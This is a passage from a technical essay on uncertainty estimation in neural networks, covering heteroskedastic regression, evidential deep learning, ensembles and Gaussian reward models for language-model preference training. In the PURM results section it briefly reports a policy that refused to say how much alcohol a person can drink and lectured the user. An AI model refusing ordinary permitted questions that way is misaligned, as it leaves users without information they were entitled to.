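Penalties on complexity can prevent either failure, but they must be balanced carefully. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, train one network for the mean and another for the precision (one over the variance), and penalise the size of each network's weights. They describe the balance with two numbers between 0 and 1, where ρ is the importance of fitting the data relative to the penalties and γ is the share of the penalty that falls on the mean network.

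Both failures appear on the resulting map. Where most of the penalty falls on the mean, the predictions flatten and the predicted variance includes structure in the data as if it were noise. The mean passes through every training label where it has almost no penalty, and the variance goes to zero. The change between these failures can be abrupt, and only a fairly narrow region between them gives sensible values for both outputs. Wong-Toi and colleagues argue that the line ρ = 1 − γ always crosses that region, so a developer can search along one line instead of the whole square.

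Their comparison with beta-NLL strongly favours this search, but the numbers look odd. They standardised the data, so always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. Beta-NLL averaged 15 on concrete strength and about 340 on yacht resistance, presumably because some runs diverged. Seitzer and colleagues had no such failures on either dataset. The penalised model itself scored 1.22 on housing prices, worse than predicting the average.

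Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, treat the model's two outputs as smooth functions and penalise how sharply each varies. They prove that the loss can fall without limit if either penalty is missing. Their proof that a solution exists with both penalties also assumes an upper limit on the precision, and so a lower limit on the variance. Without that assumption, the loss could still fall indefinitely, because a mean that passes through every label incurs only a finite penalty and a constant variance incurs none, however small it is.

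A developer who knows roughly how large the noise is can penalise implausible variance outputs directly. *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026) first trains the mean on squared error, then places a gamma prior on the predicted standard deviation to discourage unrealistically small or excessively large values. How well such a prior works depends on how accurately the developer has estimated the noise.

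### A classifier that could buy hints

Confidence outputs in classifiers can drift in the same two directions. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, wanted an image classifier to flag inputs unlike its training data. They gave it an extra output c between 0 and 1 and compared the set-up to a test in which a student may ask for hints at a small cost in marks. During training, they replaced the predicted class probabilities with

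c × prediction + (1 − c) × correct answer.

A low c therefore reduces the classification loss, and a penalty of −λ log c is the price of the hint.

If the network gives the correct class a probability p, the total loss is lowest when the confidence c equals λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), or 1 where that formula exceeds 1. With λ = 0.1, the best c is about 0.10 for p = 0.1, 0.18 for p = 0.5, and 1 for any p above 0.91. Once training has pushed every example past that threshold, setting c = 1 for all of them gives the lowest loss. DeVries and Taylor often saw c converge to 1 for all samples.

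To fix this, DeVries and Taylor set a budget for the average penalty −log c. After each weight update, they raised λ if the average penalty was above the budget and lowered it if the penalty was below. Lowering λ reduces the penalty for taking hints, so the hardest remaining examples get low confidence again. But the budget also fixes the average confidence in advance. With a budget of 0.3, the geometric mean of c tends towards 0.74 whether the classifier is right 60% or 99% of the time. So c can rank examples, which is all DeVries and Taylor used it for, but it isn't a probability of being right. In their toy experiment with a fixed budget, the lowest confidences rose as they added noise to the data, whereas we would expect a probability of being right to fall.

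The hints also weakened learning, much as a large variance does. For p = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the best c cuts the pull towards the correct class from 10 to about 0.11. DeVries and Taylor describe models that "lazily opt for free labels" instead of learning a complex boundary between classes. They switched the hints off for a random half of the examples at each step, so that hard examples regularly had their full effect on training.

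On small datasets, the classifier here also memorised every training image, so the confidence output c had no mistakes to learn from and began to drop on images that should have been easy. Distorting the training images more heavily, for example by masking random patches, restored some errors.

### Checking a variance output for hidden failures

A developer can detect variance inflation by training a second network with the same architecture on the same data, using plain squared error and stopping when its held-out error is lowest. If the second network predicts clearly better, the variance loss has made the original model less accurate, and some of the reported variance comes from signal the original could have learned. The developer should also compare the two separately on the examples with the highest predicted variance, because poor predictions on a few examples barely change the average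 error.

If the twin predicts worse, the down-weighting is probably helping. On QM9's polarisability target, for instance, training with the ordinary NLL gave a mean absolute error of 0.044, compared with 0.077 for squared error, although results varied a lot between the squared-error runs. A tie is harder to interpret because both networks may lack the same information or capacity.

The next step is to look at the examples with the highest predicted variance. Blurred images, readings from faulty sensors and ambiguous inputs suggest real noise, while clean inputs of one recognisable kind, such as collisions in a physics simulation or faces of very old people, suggest that the network has failed to learn that kind of case. Confirming such a failure requires measuring the noise.

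Repeated labels measure the noise directly, and the developer needs them only for a sample from the top of the list. Suppose the model predicts 20 with a variance of 100, and ten new labels for the same input scatter around 30 with a variance of 1. The noise variance is then about 1, and nearly all of the reported variance is the model's own error. If the labels instead scatter around 20 with a variance near 100, the reported variance was right. If they scatter much more widely than the model predicted, the reported variance has collapsed. Ten labels estimate a variance only to within about 50%, which is enough to tell 1 from 100 but not 80 from 100.

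The labels must be independent, because asking the same annotator ten times may repeat one mistake. Real scatter can also come from something missing in the inputs. *CAAL* predicts properties of air pollution from routine readings, which don't capture what the particles are made of, so nearly identical readings can have very different correct answers. More labels of the same kind would not reduce that variance, but a new measurement might.

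Where repeated labels are too expensive, the developer can train a larger network and compare the two networks' variances and errors on held-out data. If both shrink, some of the smaller network's variance came from its own limits rather than from noise. If the variances shrink and the errors do not, the larger network is memorising and its variance is collapsing. If neither changes, noise is the likely explanation, but training can stall in a larger network too, as on the sine curve, so the developer should repeat the comparison with beta-NLL or squared error before concluding that the variance is noise.

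## Asking a model to report its own lack of knowledge

A variance output combines noise and ignorance in one figure, even when the developer fits it on held-out data. Someone deciding whether to collect more labels needs to know each separately. Classifiers have the same problem. A predicted 50% could mean that the training data showed an even chance or contained almost nothing about this kind of input.

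Evidential deep learning is meant to separate the two cases by having a network predict a distribution over probabilities, called a second-order distribution. For a yes-or-no question, this is usually a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. Its mean, a / (a + b), is the predicted probability, and a larger a + b concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both have a mean of 50%, but the first puts 95% of its weight between 9% and 91%, and the second between 45% and 55%. Many practitioners interpret a + b as an amount of evidence, like a count of relevant past cases. For more than two classes, the network predicts a Dirichlet distribution instead.

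The method is popular because it takes little compute. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) notes that it needs one network and one forward pass, while the main alternatives need many models or many samples. But it only works if the training loss rewards the model for reporting the right amount of evidence.

### A fair coin under two losses

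Suppose a network is trained on tosses of a fair coin and must report a Beta distribution. If the developer scores only the distribution's mean, using the log loss, the loss on each toss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 under both Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200). The loss doesn't favour either report, however many tosses there are, so the reported evidence depends on the initial weights and how the optimiser changed them.

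The other common choice is to average the loss over the reported distribution, as if drawing a probability from it and scoring that. For Beta(a, a) with a whole number a, the average is

1/a + 1/(a + 1) + … + 1/(2a − 1).

This gives 0.833 for Beta(2, 2) and 0.694 for Beta(200, 200). The figure keeps falling towards 0.693 as a grows, so gradient descent keeps raising a. Because the log loss is convex, averaging it over a spread of probabilities always gives a higher loss than scoring their mean, so the loss is lowest when the model reports total certainty about the probability.

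The number of tosses makes no difference here either. Ten tosses give little evidence about a coin's bias, but if seven land heads, the report that scores best is still a spike at 70%, so gradient descent again trains the model to game the score.

### The penalty sets the answer

To prevent the collapse, evidential methods usually add a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, which stands for complete ignorance. A weight λ multiplies the penalty, and it applies to every training example. With the log loss and the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform), the best report for the coin has an exact form. If a share f of the tosses came up heads, it is

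Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ).

The number of tosses does not appear in it. Bayesian updating from a uniform prior, by contrast, adds one to a for every head and one to b for every tail. With half the tosses heads, the two compare as follows:

| Tosses | Bayesian updating | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(51, 51) |
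| 100 | Beta(51, 51) | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(51, 51) |
| 10,000 | Beta(5001, 5001) | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(51, 51) |

Setting λ to one over the number of tosses would reproduce the Bayesian column. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) consider shrinking λ as data accumulate, but object that the developer would then control the reported uncertainty from outside. Choosing λ this way would also be hard for a real network, where thousands of training images may bear on one input and three on another, so a single λ can't suit both.

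Shen and colleagues prove more generally that several evidential losses with quite different motivations are equivalent, and that all of them fit the network to a target distribution that doesn't depend on the sample size. For the losses built on the log loss with a uniform prior, the total evidence in that target is the number of classes plus 1/λ for every input. So a network that reached the optimum would report the same total for every kind of input it had trained on, common or rare.

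### The impossibility results

The 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues sets two minimum requirements for a loss of this kind. As the sample grows, the reported uncertainty should never rise on average, and at some point it should fall. With unlimited data, the report should converge on the true probability with full certainty. They then prove three failures:

- Averaging a convex loss, such as the log loss or the Brier score, violates the first requirement, because the best report is a single point at every sample size.
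- Adding a penalty with too large a λ violates the second requirement.
- Adding a penalty with too small a λ violates the first again.

The theorems do not rule out a range of λ in between. For the coin with log loss, the formula above does rule it out, because the report never narrows at any fixed λ above zero.

They also ran a simulation with the Brier score and measured the spread of the best report by its entropy, which runs from 0 (a single point) to 9.97 (uniform). For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy was 0 at λ = 0.00001, 4.87 at 0.1, 6.43 at 1 and 8.19 at 10, so the same data supported anything from full certainty to considerable doubt. Oddly, at λ = 0.1 the entropy fell from 7.38 after ten tosses to 1.58 after 100,000, which shouldn't happen if the penalty applies to every example. Most of the figures match a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, which amounts to Bayesian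 updating with λ setting how much each toss counts. Under that version, the best report still depends on λ but narrows as data accumulates.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extend the idea of a proper scoring rule to second-order reports and argue that no such rule rewards honesty. Suppose one forecaster's belief about a coin's chance of heads is Beta(2, 2), another's is Beta(200, 200), and each will be scored on a single toss. Both expect heads with probability 50%, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If one report is best, it is best for both, and at least one of them has to misreport to get the lowest expected loss. If several reports tie for best, the loss gives no reason to choose the honest one. This holds for every loss that compares a second-order report with one label, so none can be strictly proper.

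In their formal theorems, they make the stronger claim that even weak propriety (no report beats the honest one) is impossible if the loss meets either of two conditions. The first condition covers nearly continuous losses that are lower exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher average probability. The second covers losses that are sometimes lower for a vaguer report, which they link to heavy penalties, and they show that it also covers a well-known loss for evidential regression. The claim about the first condition seems too strong to me. With two classes, the Brier score of the average probability meets that condition, and no report beats the honest one under it. But vague and certain reports with the same mean still tie, as they did for the coin, so this exception doesn't help the method.

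Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the data, which contain only outcomes, whereas a fair test of a distribution over probabilities would need a sample of probabilities. They conclude that a learner needs a prior to learn about its own ignorance, and this prior then influences how much ignorance it reports.

### What trained networks report

Real networks may never reach the optimum of their loss, so the theorems alone don't establish how they behave. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested this on simulated data. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on each of 100 fresh datasets of the same size and recorded how much its predictions varied at each input. This reference distribution shows how far a different sample would have changed the answer, but they don't treat it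 as the one true measure of ignorance, because it depends on the architecture and the optimiser.

The inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label rose smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back. The networks were small, and the datasets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. When training averaged the loss over the reported distribution without a penalty, the networks reported almost complete certainty, as the theory predicts. Adding a penalty widened the reported distributions, but they remained far from the reference, especially between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 0.5, but the match did not improve much.

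Jürgens and colleagues then trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the starting weights. With the loss on the mean alone, the values of a and b varied widely from run to run. With the averaged loss, a and b were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. The penalty reduced both problems. They describe it as fixing an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, which the developer sets through λ. They show that if λ is too small, the budget can't cover the uncertainty in the reference distribution.

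### The case for using the ranking

Defenders of the method can accept all this and still use it. To flag inputs unlike the training data, a developer only needs them to score higher than familiar inputs, whatever the scale of the scores. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential methods do well on such tasks. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses an evidential loss to infer the relevance of search results from clicks. It acknowledges that the loss's optimum has the wrong shape and treats the output as a heuristic, relying on an entropy penalty and on stopping training before the distribution collapses to a point.

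That seems a reasonable defence, as long as nobody reads the evidence as a count of past cases. A hospital could send the 5% of scans with the least reported evidence to a specialist, but it could not conclude that a scan with an evidence total of 12 resembles twelve past cases, or that the total will rise once it collects more scans. With early stopping, the total presumably also depends on how long training ran.

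Shen and colleagues are more critical, finding that evidential methods are essentially detectors of unfamiliar inputs and share those detectors' weaknesses. Some versions train explicitly on a set of unfamiliar inputs, with the uniform distribution as the target. The ranking in those versions comes from examples the developer supplied, and it may not extend to inputs that are unfamiliar in other ways.

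### Two labels for the same input

The impossibility argument assumes that the loss uses one label at a time, so it doesn't apply when the loss uses two independent labels for the same input. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain this with X-rays that a model can't tell apart, half of which lead to a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't. One doctor's label per scan produces the same even split in both situations, but two labels distinguish them, because doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

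The same change fixes the coin example. Suppose the network sees many coins it can't tell apart and must predict two tosses of each. Beta(2, 2) implies that a coin that has just landed heads will do so again with probability 60%, whereas Beta(200, 200) implies 50.1%. The ordinary log loss on both tosses, averaged over coins, then favours the true report in either world:

| | Report Beta(2, 2) | Report Beta(200, 200) |
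|---|---|---|
| Every coin is fair | 1.407 | 1.386 |
| The coins' biases follow Beta(2, 2) | 1.366 | 1.386 |

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. The network predicts one label, then predicts the second with the first as an extra input. They compare it to a student who may peek at someone else's answer, since only a student who doesn't know the answer gains by peeking. To measure ignorance about an answer y, the developer computes

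p(y) × (p(y given y) − p(y)),

where the middle term is the probability of y after the network has received y as the first label. For a network that predicts 50% heads, this is 0 if all the coins are fair and 0.25 if half have two heads and half have two tails. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, this quantity equals the variance of the true probabilities among inputs the network doesn't distinguish. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from many people, its estimates were better calibrated than those of the existing methods they tested.

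Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extend the method to regression, using the covariance between the two predicted values. They demonstrate it on wind-tunnel data; laboratories often already take the repeated measurements it needs. They also prove that if a developer has only one label and enters it twice, the covariance equals the total variance, including noise. A coin known to be fair would then look the same as a coin the network knows nothing about.

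Two labels per input are enough to estimate a variance, but recovering the whole distribution takes more. Ahdritz and colleagues show that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels per input. They acknowledge that some labels can't be repeated, such as a health outcome that happens once per patient. The guarantees are also averages over inputs from the same source as the training data, so they don't apply to strange inputs, where the evidential ranking is supposed to help.

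### Forecasting what more data would change

Another group of proposals defines ignorance by how further data would change a model's predictions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) considers how predictions change as the training set grows, instead of assuming ideal Bayesian updating. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) treats uncertainty about a student as uncertainty about the answers the student hasn't yet given, and uses that uncertainty to choose the next question.

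For the coin, ten more tosses would typically move a Bayesian's estimate by 19 percentage points starting from Beta(2, 2), and by 0.4 points starting from Beta(200, 200). A forecast of that movement can turn out wrong, unlike a belief about a hidden probability. This requires extra information, either a run of observations of the same coin or student or a record of models trained on growing datasets. The forecast must also specify which data will arrive, since more of the same data may not help, as Young showed.

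*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives the training objective from possibility theory, a formalism for incomplete knowledge, so the reported lack of knowledge depends on the assumptions in that derivation. The method needs no repeated observations.

### What ensemble disagreement measures

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, and the spread of their predictions serves as the estimate of ignorance. The impossibility results don't apply to ensembles because each member reports only a single probability, which an ordinary proper loss scores, and the developer measures the spread afterwards. No member outputs the spread, so gradient descent can't lower the loss by shrinking it.

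Disagreement between ensemble members measures how sensitive the result is to whatever the developer varied between them. Suppose a coin gave seven heads in ten tosses. Members that differ only in their starting weights will all settle on 70%, and they would agree just as closely after ten thousand tosses with the same share of heads. If each member instead trains on a bootstrap sample (ten tosses drawn with replacement from the original ten), their estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.14, which falls to 0.014 with 1,000 tosses. Disagreement then shrinks as the data grow, as Bengs and colleagues asked, with no λ to set. In large networks, different starting weights do produce disagreement, mostly where the data leave room for several answers.

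Shen and colleagues use bootstrapping to repair evidential learning. They train a group of networks on resampled data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the distribution of the group's predictions. Those predictions supply the sample of probabilities that ordinary data lack. The method beat existing evidential methods on the tasks they tested, but it loses much of their saving in computation.

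Ensembles miss any error that all their members share. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) cites earlier work that splits epistemic uncertainty into variance, which disagreement can capture, and bias, which is intractable in practice. Johnson and colleagues show the effect on a function that varies both slowly and quickly. Given plenty of data, their ensemble had low uncertainty near zero even though it still failed to fit the function there. (The evidential network made the opposite mistake elsewhere, with high uncertainty where it fitted well.) The networks that failed to learn the sine curve would probably have agreed too, since the failure recurred with other random seeds.

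A developer can test an ensemble's disagreement, but needs more than one label per input. Hoarau proposes a check that uses single labels. Among inputs with the same reported distribution, the average squared gap between the observed frequency and the members' predictions should equal the reported variance. This catches a wrong mean but not a wrong variance, because the condition holds whenever the mean is right. For a fair coin, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both pass.

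Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, use two labels per input, coded 1 or 0. The product of the two labels averages to the square of the true probability, which gives information about spread that a single label lacks. They add a little random noise to the ensemble's mean and variance, then fit smooth curves that predict the first label and the product from these noisy values. They use the curves to calculate a corrected mean and variance. The remaining error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of label pairs. The developer doesn't have to retrain the ensemble, and only the calibration set needs double labels.

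## Training a reward model to report its own variance

A reward model has less information for learning its variance than a regression network does. A regression network that predicts depth, for example, can have its predictions compared with a sensor's numerical readings, but a preference label records only which of two responses somebody chose.

### Learning scores from choices

Most reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If response A has the score r_A and response B has r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

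P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of 0 gives 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss is the logarithmic score of the actual choice. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for building and evaluating reward models that report uncertainty, notes that the usual model outputs a single score and neglects the epistemic uncertainty from training on a finite dataset.

A Gaussian reward model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response. The idea goes back to Thurstone's work on comparisons in the 1920s. A person's opinion of a response is a random draw from its Gaussian, and the person prefers whichever response gets the higher draw. The probability is then

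P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Some newer models keep the Bradley-Terry formula and average it over the Gaussians. That average has no exact formula, but Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use a close approximation:

P(A over B) ≈ σ(d / √(1 + πv/8)).

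Here d is A's mean minus B's, and v is the sum of the two variances. When v = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

### A pair ranked the wrong way

Suppose a person preferred B, but the model puts A ahead by 2. The table compares this pair with one that the model ranks correctly by the same margin. The last column gives the pull on the means, which here is the slope of the loss with respect to the lead.

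| Total variance v | Loss, wrong by 2 | Loss, right by 2 | Pull on the means, wrong by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

As the predicted variance increases, the loss on a misranked pair falls towards 0.69, which is the loss for giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The loss on a correctly ranked pair rises towards the same value. Gradient descent therefore raises the variance on pairs the model misranks and lowers it on pairs it ranks correctly.

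In regression, the loss on a single example is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error. When a reward model misranks a pair and the means are fixed, any increase in variance lowers the loss on that pair, so there is no best variance. Only correctly ranked pairs that involve the same responses or depend on the same network weights counteract this.

The gradient on the means also shrinks, though less than in regression. Without variance, the misranked pair's gradient is more than seven times as large as the correctly ranked pair's (0.88 against 0.12). Once the misranked pair's variance reaches 100, its gradient is slightly smaller than that of a correctly ranked pair with no variance. Lee and colleagues prove that the gradients vanish as the variance grows, and present this as a way to give uncertain estimates less influence.

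As in regression, learning the right answer would lower the loss further. If the model reversed its ranking to put B ahead by 2, the loss would be 0.13.

A developer also can't tell from a growing variance why the model was wrong. Suppose the model can't distinguish many pairs from one another and scores A ahead by 2 in all of them, which means it predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. A variance that starts at zero will grow if people choose B in more than 12% of these pairs, because the model is then overconfident. People might choose B half the time because opinions differ, or every time because B is plainly better and the model has missed it. Both cases raise the variance, but the upward push is more than twice as strong in the second.

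Real disagreement also doesn't have to show up in the variance. If 70% of people choose A, the model can match that figure with a lead of 2 and a total variance of about 12, or with a lead of 0.85 and no variance, and the loss on those pairs is the same either way.

### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this kind in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, and they consider the behaviour in the table an advantage. PURM is an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model that outputs the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation. They train it on ordinary preference pairs with the averaged Bradley-Terry loss, so it needs no extra labels.

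Sun and colleagues explain this by the shape of the curve σ, which bends downwards to the right of zero and upwards to the left. Spreading a Gaussian around a positive lead therefore lowers the average probability, while spreading it around a negative lead raises it. They conclude that the model becomes confident about correct predictions and unsure about incorrect ones, which "aligns with human intuition". This is partly fair, since a model that is often wrong ought to report more uncertainty, but the variance also covers preferences that the model merely failed to learn.

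When used only to score responses, PURM did slightly better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, it ranked 84.2% of pairs correctly, against 82.9% for the Bradley-Terry model and 84.8% for the average of five Bradley-Terry models. On the benchmark's hard chat questions it ranked 50.2% correctly, about chance, with an average loss of 1.02. Giving each response a 50% chance of being better would have produced a loss of 0.69. However, Sun and colleagues present these scores as a test of the reward estimates, so the loss may not take the variance into account.

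#### Why they did not use the standard deviation

They found that the raw standard deviation is a poor measure of uncertainty, because its meaning depends on how far apart the means are. Their replacement measures how much a response's Gaussian overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

overlap = √(2 s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The overlap between two responses' reward distributions equals 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 when they are far apart. Two responses with standard deviations of 2 and means 10 apart have an overlap of 0.04. With standard deviations of 1 and means 2 apart, the overlap rises to 0.61, even though each distribution is narrower. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses.

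This measure depends on the mean as well as the variance. A response with an ordinary score overlaps with many others even if its own variance is small, while a response with an extremely high score overlaps with few and so looks certain, even when the high score is a mistake.

#### Flipped labels and unfamiliar data

To test whether PURM detects noisy labels, Sun and colleagues reversed different shares of the training preferences and trained a new model on each version. PURM's reported uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell. This is the right pattern, because a dataset with every label reversed is consistent and teaches the opposite preference. Neither the five-model ensemble nor a single model with several reward outputs showed it.

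The test is weaker evidence about the variance output than it seems. With half the labels reversed at random, the best prediction for every pair is 50%, so even an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would move its scores closer together. If each of those scores had a fixed standard deviation of 1, the average overlap would rise and fall in much the same way. Sun and colleagues measured the other two methods by the spread of their scores, so the comparison changed both the metric and the model. Computing the overlap with the standard deviations held constant would show how much the learned ones contribute.

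They also compared the chat questions with five datasets unlike the training data, two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM reported lower uncertainty on chat than on the other five, while the other methods reported similar uncertainty on all of them. This is useful to anyone who wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs. However, the loss doesn't train for it, because it only scores pairs in the training set. The overlap would also rise if the model gave unfamiliar responses similar means.

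#### Results in policy training

The last test used the reward model to train a policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the uncertainty subtracted from the reward. A language model judged the policy's answers against those of GPT-4o.

| Reward model | Highest win rate | Training step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
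| PURM with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The untrained policy won 14.6% of the time. In one of the failures Sun and colleagues describe, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model refused to say how much alcohol a person can drink per day and lectured the user, whereas the policy trained with PURM discussed safe limits.

Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, so adding the variance output did little to improve the policy through better mean estimates. Using the raw standard deviation as the penalty produced a worse policy than using the overlap.

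### Why preferences alone do not fix the variance

A more basic reason to distrust the raw standard deviation is that preferences can't determine it in the Thurstone version of the model, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

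Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant doesn't change the predicted probability, because the constant cancels in the fraction inside Φ. For example, suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A's lead is 1 and the combined standard deviation is 1, so the predicted probability is Φ(1), or 84%. Multiplying all four numbers by ten raises both the lead and the combined standard deviation to 10, so the prediction is still 84%, but A's variance rises from 0.36 to 36. The loss is the same on every possible dataset, so more comparisons can't show which variance is right.

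Statisticians have long fixed the scale by convention. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025), for example, does so by setting the noise in Thurstone's model to 1. This loses nothing when all responses share one noise level. But the convention no longer applies once the network predicts a separate standard deviation for each response, and the scale then presumably depends on the starting weights, the regularisation and how long training ran.

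PURM's scale is partly fixed, because σ contains a fixed amount of noise. With a lead of 1 and a total variance of 1, PURM predicts 70%. Multiplying the means and standard deviations by ten raises that to 82.9%, and multiplying by ten again raises it only to 83.1%. So σ constrains the scale while the learned variances are small, but has little effect once they are large.

The freedom is greater when the data cover many prompts, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the constant can therefore differ from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example, a correct sum had a variance of 0.1 and a decent poem had a variance of 1.5. Dividing the means and standard deviations of all responses to the poetry prompt by ten would lower the poem's variance to 0.015,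 less than the sum's, without changing any predictions. A real network is smooth enough to tie the constants for similar prompts together to some extent, but nothing in the preference data requires this.

Preference data also doesn't fix the average level of the scores, which affects ensembles too. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models identically and compared their scores for the same responses. On reasoning questions, the variance of the better response's score averaged 4.71, but the variance of its lead over the worse response averaged only 0.09. If the models had made independent errors on the two responses, the variance of the lead would have been about twice that of a single score. Most of the spread therefore came from shifts that both responses shared, which don't affect which one wins. On chat questions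 the two variances were much closer, at 4.22 and 2.37. Ensemble spread should therefore be used as a measure of uncertainty only after subtracting a common reference point from the scores.

#### Equal means hide every variance

Choosing a scale and an average level doesn't always solve the problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that even with both fixed, pairwise choices can't recover the means and covariances of Gaussian opinions that may be correlated across responses. In the simplest case, all the responses have equal means, so every pair splits 50:50 whatever the variances.

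Choices among three responses contain the missing information about variance. Suppose three responses have the same mean and independent standard deviations of 1, 1 and 10. In pairwise comparisons, each wins half the time. When all three are compared, the response with standard deviation 10 tends to be either the best or the worst, so it comes first about 48% of the time and the other two about 26% each. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine the means and covariances, up to the same two conventions. A developer who wants to learn variances should consider collecting best-of-three choices.

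### Which uses survive a change of scale

A use of the variance is safe if multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same constant doesn't change its result. The table shows the effect of doubling them for two responses to the same prompt.

| | Original | Everything doubled |
|---|---|---|
| A: mean, standard deviation | 3, 1 | 6, 2 |
| B: mean, standard deviation | 2, 0.5 | 4, 1 |
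| Predicted chance that people prefer A | 81% | 81% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | A 2, B 1.5 | A 4, B 3 |
| Mean minus variance | A 2, B 1.75 | A 2, B 3 |
| Standard deviation above 1.5 | neither | A |

Ranking responses to the same prompt by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation still gives the same order, because both terms grow by the same factor. This holds for any multiple the developer chooses. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the order either.

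Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean reward can rank responses differently when the rewards are rescaled. Doubling the rewards doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, which turned a preference for A into a preference for B. A developer who tunes the multiple for one trained model can't assume that it suits the next, even if the two models predict every preference identically.

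Absolute thresholds fail for the same reason. A rule such as "send the response to a person if the standard deviation exceeds 1.5" depends on a unit that the training data doesn't define. Sending the 5% of responses with the largest standard deviations would still select the same responses if every standard deviation were multiplied by the same constant, but not if the constant differed between prompts.

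The scale also matters whenever the reward is added to a term measured in other units. Policy training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Doubling the means and standard deviations doubles the reward but not that penalty, which then restrains the policy half as much. PURM's overlap score doesn't change with the scale, because its formula contains only ratios, but Sun and colleagues subtract it from a mean that does. The weight of 10 they give the overlap is therefore tied to the scale of the model they trained.

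Dividing all scores by the spread of the means on a fixed set of responses takes almost no extra work and removes a global constant factor, but it doesn't remove any differences between prompts.

### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding another kind of label. For each response, a label says whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one, which amounts to sorting responses into bad, middling and good. If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, the Gaussian model gives the probability of passing each as

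q₁ = Φ((m − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((m − τ₂) / s).

These are two equations in two unknowns. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the values that Φ turns into q₁ and q₂, the solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s z₁.

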